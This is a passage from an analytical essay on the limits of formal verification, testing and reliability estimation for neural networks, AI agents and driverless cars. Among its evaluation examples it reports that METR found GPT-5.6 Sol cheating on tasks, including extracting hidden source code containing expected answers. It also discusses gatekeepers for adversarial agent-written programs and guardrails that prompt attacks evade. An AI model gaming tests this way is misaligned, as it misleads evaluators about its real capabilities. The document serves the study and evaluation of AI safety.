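The proofs about compiled RISC-V code show that the third row is realistic for ordinary software. Nobody has done the same for a large neural network running on a graphics processor, which would involve far more code and a much more complicated machine.

The premises in the right-hand column are empirical, as Fetzer argued claims about a physical machine must be, but engineers can make most of them easier to support. If they fix the order of addition, for example, an inspector can check a setting instead of guessing how a busy server will behave. Hardware faults are harder to rule out. A chip may be defective even if its design is correct, and a stray particle can flip a bit in memory during a flight. Engineers can only measure how often such faults occur,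 add error detection or duplicate processors, and include the remaining rate in the total. For the collision-avoidance network, an undetected hardware fault in 1 encounter in 100,000 would raise the limit from 4 to 4.1 unacceptable pieces of advice in 10,000 encounters.

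## Whether the specification covers the behaviour that matters

If an aircraft runs exactly the network its engineers verified, down to the order of the additions, the network meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the engineers needed. People want a collision-avoidance system to keep aircraft apart, a car to notice pedestrians and a chatbot to give harmless answers. A verifier can only check conditions on lists of numbers, and nobody knows how to write some of these requirements in that form.

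### Requirements about pixels and words

The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities that engineers already use, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so "the intruder approaches from the left" can be written as a range of angles. But in an image, a single pixel value means almost nothing. *CAMUS* (2019) considers the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian. To check this on an image, we need to know whether it contains pedestrians and where they are, and we have no formal way to determine this from the pixels.

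Defining a pedestrian by body parts doesn't help because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head" are just as hard to specify. If engineers had an exact rule for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, they could run that rule in the car instead of the network. Harmlessness is even harder to specify, since the same answer about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger somebody else.

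*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives this as a reason that verification research has concentrated on local robustness, which is well defined even when nobody can say what the right output is. VNN-LIB, the usual file format for specifications, reflects that history and cannot express a property that relates two networks.

Researchers have found ways to bring concepts like "pedestrian" into a proof. *CAMUS* does this by including the simulator that draws the image. The simulator takes settings *s*, which list the pedestrians and their positions, and produces an image *g*(*s*). The specification can require the car's response to *g*(*s*) to avoid every pedestrian listed in *s*. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a second network to draw the images, so that a verifier can analyse both networks as one. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous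 Vehicles* (2025) uses a generative model in a similar way, for a controller that must turn right whenever the image shows a right turn. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a separately trained "specification network" in place of the missing definition. Regulators might one day supply such networks as references.

Each of these methods adds an empirical premise. A theorem about simulated streets covers real ones only if the simulator can generate every image the camera will capture. Similarly, a specification might require the car to brake whenever a reference network detects a pedestrian. If that network misses people in wheelchairs, the verifier can prove that a car meets the specification even though it would hit them.

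### From metres to network inputs

Even when every input has a clear meaning, engineers state requirements in metres while the network receives rescaled numbers. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs stated in metres with proofs about the rescaled numbers. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind and an imperfect position sensor. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

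They divide the proof into three lemmas:

1. The car stays on the road if its controller has a certain property. Whenever the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the road plus the sensor error), the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. The controller has that property if the network has a corresponding property on its rescaled inputs.
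3. The network has the corresponding property.

They proved the first lemma in Agda, a proof assistant, and gave the third to a network verifier called Marabou. The second depends on the rescaling, which turns a reading of *x* metres into (*x* + 4)/8. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With *x*₀ and *x*₁ for the rescaled current and previous readings and *y* for the output, the network has to satisfy

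2.75 < 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y* < 5.25

for all readings within those limits. Few people would recognise this as a rule about staying on a road. Suppose an engineer later changed the rescaling to cover −5 to 5 metres and forgot to update the formula. The number 0.90625 would then stand for about 4.06 metres, and the verifier would settle a question about some other controller without any warning.

Engineers usually write such a specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree. Cordeiro and colleagues report discrepancies between training objectives and verified properties even for simple robustness. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the specification once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the compiler's translations for training and verification are sound.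 They did not prove this for its translation into the proof assistant Agda. If someone retrains the network, it no longer matches its stored fingerprint, and Agda rejects the old proof.

Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Daggitt and colleagues call their car example a toy and admit that Vehicle is not easy to apply to language or vision, where there is no clear specification to compile.

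### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness does not require defining a pedestrian, but each proof covers only small changes to one photograph. A new photograph of the same street will usually differ from it by far more. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that network designers ideally want to know about robustness around all "relevant" inputs. Most verifiers, however, take one input at a time.

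A useful specification cannot require robustness around every possible image. A series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If no such change could alter the class, the network would have to give every picture the same class. Someone therefore has to choose which images matter, and the set of images that a camera might really take is about as hard to specify as the concept of a pedestrian.

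The proof also depends on how the verifier measures change. If each pixel may change by at most 2/255, brightening the whole picture by three levels falls outside the domain, although hardly anyone would notice it. A sticker on a road sign also falls outside it, because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Engineers can write further specifications for brightness, rotation or blur, but only for changes they have thought of. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough ε adds images to the domain that should get a different label, such as a handwritten 1 with an added stroke that makes it a 7.

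A robust answer can still be wrong, because some definitions of local robustness, such as the one in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), require only that the network's answer stay the same. A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust in this sense. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) excludes such a network by starting from a sample "of correct class c" and requiring the network to return *c*. But somebody has to supply the correct class, and the verifier cannot detect whether that person mislabelled a stop sign. Nobody has labelled the images that arrive when the network is in use, so a verifier fast enough to run in the car could prove that an answer is stable but not that it is right.

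*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls robustness and accuracy "two disjoint concepts" and warns that a robustness guarantee could give users of a system such as air traffic control a false sense of security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues still found in *Position* (2025) that people expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the certificates deliver.

### Certified accuracy is an estimate

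Researchers often summarise robustness proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Suppose 620 of 1,000 images meet both conditions. Each of the 620 proofs is deductive, and given the labels, the count also follows deductively. The claim that 62 per cent of new images will meet both conditions is ampliative. If the test images are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

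The proofs do not narrow this margin, which would be just as wide for an ordinary accuracy of 62 per cent on the same images. It narrows only with more images, and the 66.04 per cent that Konstantin Kaulen reported for 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.9 points.

The verifier may also have run out of time on some of the other 380 images, so the share on which the network is truly correct and robust could be higher than 62 per cent. The estimate applies to only one set of weights. As its title indicates, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* concerns how much certified robustness differs between networks trained from different random seeds. A developer who retrains a network therefore needs to run the verifier again before quoting a figure.

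### Scoring rules are specifications too

Testers also face the problem of specification, because they have to decide which outputs count as failures. A person can judge outputs case by case, without a definition that covers every possible input, which is an advantage over proof, but the meaning of the result still depends on the scoring rule.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

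| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and far outside the interval around the lowest. That interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the reader would score the attempts differently. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR trusts its tasks least at the very long horizons that the most generous scoring rule produces.

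No statistical method can determine which of these rules to use, because they measure different things. A company that wants software written within its instructions should count cheating as failure, but a security team that wants to know what the model can achieve by any means has reason to count some of it as success.

Automatic scoring can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the goal. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a software bug and scores its repair by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

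In some of the audited tasks, a model could follow the description exactly and still fail the tests. The tests in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. The tests in another 18.8 per cent checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

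Some models passed anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could, for some tasks, reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. So the faulty tests made models look worse than they were, while exposure during training made them look better, and the two errors may not cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too weak and accept incomplete repairs. Human reviewers selected weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found them in only 4.1 per cent.

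Weak tests matter most for certification. If a model passes 10,000 weak tests without a failure, the rule of three bounds how often it will fail tests of that kind, but not how often its repairs are wrong, because a wrong repair can still pass a weak test.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that no one could verify an AI system's behaviour even with a perfect specification. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed impossibility theorems and concluded that the deductive ones rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security. They also found that some theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use.

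The usual starting point is Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program stops, by adding an instruction to do the forbidden thing once the program stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

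The theorem shows that no verifier can always finish with the right answer if it must handle every program and programs have unlimited time and memory. It still allows proofs about particular programs, verifiers that sometimes give up, and verifiers that always succeed on a restricted class of programs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume that someone has already written a computable "judge" that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, which treats the whole problem of specification as solved. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI program whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

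Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs and does not rule out verifying a fixed feed-forward network on a bounded input domain. Such a network performs the same limited number of operations on every input and always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, one could run it on all 2^*L* inputs and ask the judge about each output, so the question is decidable. The obstacle is computing time. Checking every input would take far too long even for small images, and branch and bound can take too long as well.

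Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, or run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a safe default. This works for any model that always stops, but they admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes the opposite view for systems that can carry out any computation and face an infinite range of inputs. It adds, from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that some safe systems would have no proof of safety within a given formal framework, though others could have one.

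### Agents that write programs

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but an agent runs the model in a loop, stores notes in files, and writes and executes programs. Without a limit on time and memory, these programs can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then implies that no checker can correctly decide, for all of them, whether they have a given non-trivial behavioural property.

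*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) analyses a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant submits and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper relies on certificates that a machine can check in finite time. For each of three rules, the next table shows whether such a certificate could exist for every program that breaks the rule, and whether one could exist for every program that obeys it.

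| Rule | Certificates for all violations? | Certificates for all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes |

A finite record of a run can prove that a program has performed a forbidden operation, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

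If a program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox until the limit and observe what it does. Reading the code isn't always faster. A program could run the gatekeeper's own checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes before the limit is wrong about that program, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes run for about as long as the program is allowed to. Deployed agents usually have time limits, so for them the theorem is about how long checking takes.

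These are worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is less reassuring if the assistant is itself a capable adversary. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It can admit programs in a form it can check and reject the rest, as long as it accepts every program it is required to accept. It can also block a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. This is straightforward when the operation is a single recognisable instruction, such as opening a safe, but not when it is misleading a customer.

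### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. A peer-reviewed journal published the paper in May 2026.

The proof uses the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, since one can always lengthen a forbidden request with harmless text. For any number *n*, only finitely many algorithms are *n* bits or shorter, so the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for infinitely many blocked prompts *x*.

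A program could search through blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The program needs only some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output an *x*, the statement about that *x* would be false. So when *n* is large, a checker that accepts only valid proofs never accepts one for this statement, although the statement is often true.

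Vassilev's theorem does not support his inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could output the prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining that. The prompts in the proof are also, by his definition, ones that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A guardrail that rejects everything except the exact question "What time is it?" is finite and blocks infinitely many prompts. The theorem also applies to this guardrail's checker, yet no adversarial prompt gets past the guardrail.

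A second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Vassilev assumes that a policy has far fewer guardrails than there are possible adversarial prompts, but a single rule can block any number of prompts. In one of the two cases in his proof, the statement about algorithm length is false for every blocked prompt, so a checker that fails to prove it is working correctly.

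The conclusion may well be true of chatbots that accept ordinary language and try to be useful, but the evidence for it is ampliative. Attackers keep finding new prompts that work, and Vassilev cites recent findings that prompt-based attacks on agents almost always succeed. He advises companies to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The record of successful attacks is enough to justify this advice without any appeal to Gödel.

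## Whether testing can establish very low failure rates

A tester with a trustworthy scoring rule can soon show that a network fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, but some systems have to be far more reliable. US guidance for airliners calls for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight (10⁻⁹ per hour), although it left software faults out of that figure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

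### A billion hours without a failure

By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one system running day and night. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that if a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, a tester would wait on average 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but testers of fault-tolerant computers could rarely afford more than ten.

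Testing time depends more on the number of inputs than on the hours of operation. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system handled only one an hour and each test took a tenth of a second, testing time would fall to 32 years, or to 16 months at one input a day. Testers can therefore establish quite low failure rates for a network that answers occasional questions, if they can score the answers fast enough.

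Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that scores the results can be trusted completely. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the scoring program cannot recognise some kind of failure, a trillion clean tests do not reduce that chance.

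Testers usually repair the faults they find, but this helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this pattern for six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault, especially if it means retraining a network.

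### Several versions of the same program

Engineers protect hardware by duplicating it, and some hoped to protect software similarly, by having separate teams write several versions and using the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, this is a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, although no version has been tested to a rate below one failure in a million executions. Without independence, the hourly rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 200.

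Testing can't establish the missing assumption, that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who concluded from this that the versions were independent would calculate a joint failure rate over 300 times too low.

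John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found joint failures so common that they rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two networks trained on similar photographs would presumably both perform poorly on the same foggy street.

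### What a prior can add

Bayesian methods can combine test results with other reasons for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Someone who starts by treating every λ as equally likely, and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of surviving another *t* hours at

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

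A system that has run without failure therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. For an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without failure. Reducing the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion requires about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached without a prior.

Engineers usually know something about a system's developers and their methods before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident the engineers would already have to be for a test to support a very low failure rate. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the engineers want to conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, they would have had to put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

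The prior then needs its own evidence. If a development method has produced ten reliable enough systems out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next system won't be reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

Some people took these results to mean that engineers should not put numbers on software failure at all. Under aviation's software standard, developers already followed good practice instead of demonstrating a failure rate. British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower rate had to have other protection. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify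 reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. The lowest failure rate that testing can establish seems to depend on the system, the evidence and the budget, and for flight controllers it is still far higher than 10⁻⁹.

### Test mileage for driverless cars

The target for cars is much easier. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. If each mile counts as one test, the exact formula for tests without a failure gives the number of miles as

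*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

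Strigini, quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), thinks this conclusion is right if miles without an accident are the only evidence. He adds that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. The largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano and colleagues (2025). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises its results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its own study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims.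 The table lists these results alongside Waymo's own latest figures.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
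| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |

The advantage over human drivers is large in every row, but its size depends on the place and the benchmark. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. People also fail to report about half of their crashes, so the researchers had to judge which driverless crashes a person would have reported, and they kept only 22 per cent of the 736 they examined. But the estimate for injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a reduction of 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles, and Waymo's figure after 38 times as many miles is 82 per cent.

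Waymo's total is just under 275 million miles, but nobody can apply Kalra and Paddock's formula to it, because Waymo publishes deaths and serious injuries as a single category. The evidence for that combined category is strong. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact 95 per cent upper bound after three events is 7.75 events, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. A similar conclusion about deaths requires the assumption that they fall roughly in line with serious injuries. This is plausible, but a car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. The calculation also treats successive versions of the software as a single driver.

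### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers can sometimes estimate much lower rates with importance sampling, in which they draw extra inputs from regions where they expect failures and give those inputs less weight to compensate. The unit-square network with three units fails on one input in 80,000, always near the corner where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. If a tester suspects that corner and draws 1,000 inputs with *x*₁ and *x*₂ both above 0.99, about 125 will fail. This small square is a ten-thousandth of the whole, so the estimated failure rate is 0.125 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of only about 8 per cent of the estimate.

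The estimate is correct only if there are no failures elsewhere. As a precaution, the tester could draw half the inputs from the whole square, but a second small failing region would be as easy to miss as before. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* applies a similar idea to driving. It estimates an accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving, with weights assigned by a learning system. If those weights are wrong for a particular car, the estimated accident rate for that car will also be wrong.

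Splitting requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing, but no guess about where the failures are. The tester draws random inputs, keeps those with the highest scores, makes slightly altered copies of them, keeps the highest-scoring copies, and repeats the process. The failure rate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. On the unit square, *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ would be a good score, since the network fails when *s* exceeds 1.995. Stages at 1.5, 1.85, 1.95, 1.985 and 1.995 would each pass between 9 and 12.5 per cent of the inputs from the previous stage, and multiplying these shares gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. A few thousand inputs in total are enough for a reasonable estimate.

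Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar used splitting on neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019). They estimated the share of inputs around a given input that violate a property, using the network's outputs to measure how close an input is to a violation. A very small estimate suggests that violations are rare or absent but doesn't prove it.

Splitting therefore assumes that the score changes as inputs approach failure. On the unit-square network, the output *y* would be a poor score because it is exactly 1 for every *s* from 1 to 1.99. An input next to the failing corner scores no better than one far away, so the tester has to sample almost at random. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same problem in ordinary software, where failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from a gradual increase in some measurable stress.

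### Using the least favourable prior

Littlewood, Strigini and others at City, University of London, also developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state one or two beliefs they can defend instead of a full prior. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *h*. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly *h*/10 with probability 0.9 and just above *h* with probability 0.1. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is no worse than a human driver are

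9 · e^(0.9*hn*) to 1.

To be 95 per cent confident, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles. If they had started with only 50 per cent confidence, they would need about 300 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure, so a weak prior does very little to reduce the testing needed under this method.

Proof can supply a stronger one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proving the absence of bugs is evidence that a program has no faults at all, and not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Let θ be the engineers' prior probability that a program is perfect in this sense. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next input fails is at most about

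((1 − θ)/θ) · 1/(e*n*).

With θ = 0.9 and 10,000 tests, this is about four in a million. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put it at one in 10,000.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. It is also hard to believe that a network that classifies photographs is perfect, since people disagree about some of the right answers. Perfection is more plausible for a narrow property, such as a limit on a controller's output.

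### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can learn more from a language model than whether it passed or failed, because it assigns a probability to every reply it could produce. They can calculate that a harmful reply had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without waiting to see it. Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used this to build a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would show some unwanted behaviour. They studied how the largest of these probabilities, *p*, grows with the number of queries, since a deployed model will receive worse queries than any in a small test.

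They found that −ln *p* falls roughly as a power of the number of queries. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest probability of the unwanted reply is e⁻²⁰ among 100 queries and e⁻¹⁰ among 10,000. Then −ln *p* halves each time the number of queries grows a hundredfold, so it should be 5 among a million queries and 2.5 among 100 million. The worst of 100 million queries would therefore get the unwanted reply about 8 per cent of the time, though the worst of the 10,000 tested got it less than once in 20,000 attempts.

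Jones and colleagues checked forecasts like this against larger sets of queries. The method could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the largest probability among the 10,000 queries had happened to be e⁻¹², the forecast for 100 million would fall from 8 per cent to about 1 per cent. The method also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that later queries come from the same source, so a new kind of attack could produce the behaviour far more often than forecast.

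### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of a rare failure by analysing a network's weights. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu start from a habit of informal mathematical reasoning. If someone knows the averages of two quantities but knows of no connection between them, they can sensibly use the product of the averages as a first estimate of the average of the product, and revise it if they find a connection.

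Suppose a network fails only when three internal signals are on at once, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the failure rate is one in a billion. Now suppose an analyst finds from the weights that the first two signals depend on the same feature of the input, so that the second is on half the time when the first is. The estimate rises to one in two million.

This estimate is an ampliative inference rather than a proof. A new fact about the weights can overturn it, and its presumption can be wrong even if every calculation is correct. Unlike sampling, it gives no confidence bound, because the analyst doesn't infer the rate from a set of observed cases. Its advantage over proof is that it need not assume the worst about every patternless deviation, as Gross and colleagues had to in their short proofs about transformers. It can instead presume that the deviations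 are unrelated, which can let them largely cancel out.

Butler and Finelli would recognise the presumption of independence, since it failed when Knight and Leveson tested it on programs. ARC's researchers don't treat it as a fact about the network, and they expect to correct it by finding the dependences that matter. This difference helps only if they can find them. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general procedure can use the presumption without also accepting bad arguments.

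In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested some practical methods on small transformers. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about four billion random runs, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. One method splits the network's final internal values into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into over four billion artificial ones. Methods of this type did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still.

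These methods still ran the network, so they only partly tested the idea of estimating from weights. ARC has since adopted a stricter standard, which is that an estimate derived from the weights should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. Its early results mainly concerned networks with random weights, which lack most of the structure that makes a trained network hard to analyse.

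### Checking forecasts against deployments

Every method of estimating failure rates too low for a sample to measure directly relies on an assumption that the sample cannot test. Large deployments can test some of these assumptions. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a forecast that, for example, between 5 and 50 of its first 100 million replies will contain a certain behaviour, then count those replies after release. One correct forecast would be weak evidence, but if a method's 90 per cent ranges contained the true count in about 90 of 100 such forecasts, covering different models and behaviours, engineers would have good reason to trust its next forecast of the same kind.

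People would have to check the results of any program used to count failures. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag about 10,000 harmless replies among 100 million, and people would have to find the few real failures among the flagged replies. They would also have to read a random sample of the replies that the program passed to estimate how many failures it missed. Companies would also have to publish the totals. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other driverless companies in its data do not release their mileage.

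A good record supports a method only at the failure rates the deployments could measure. Butler and Finelli warn that a model accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at extremely low ones, and that no feasible experiment would reveal the error. For a chatbot with billions of replies, the measurable range includes most of the rates anyone would want to forecast. But a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly only about 100 million hours in 30 years, a tenth of the time in which one failure would be expected at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

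## Whether tested behaviour predicts behaviour in deployment

A developer who runs enough tests can measure a moderate failure rate precisely, but that rate applies to the inputs the testers drew. It also applies to deployment if the deployment inputs are exchangeable with the test inputs, meaning that swapping a tested case for a future one changes none of the probabilities. Exchangeability is an empirical premise, and Hume's problem applies to it. It is also rarely exactly true, because hospitals buy new scanners, taxis start serving new streets, and people ask a chatbot different things once they get used to it.

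### Bounds when the inputs change

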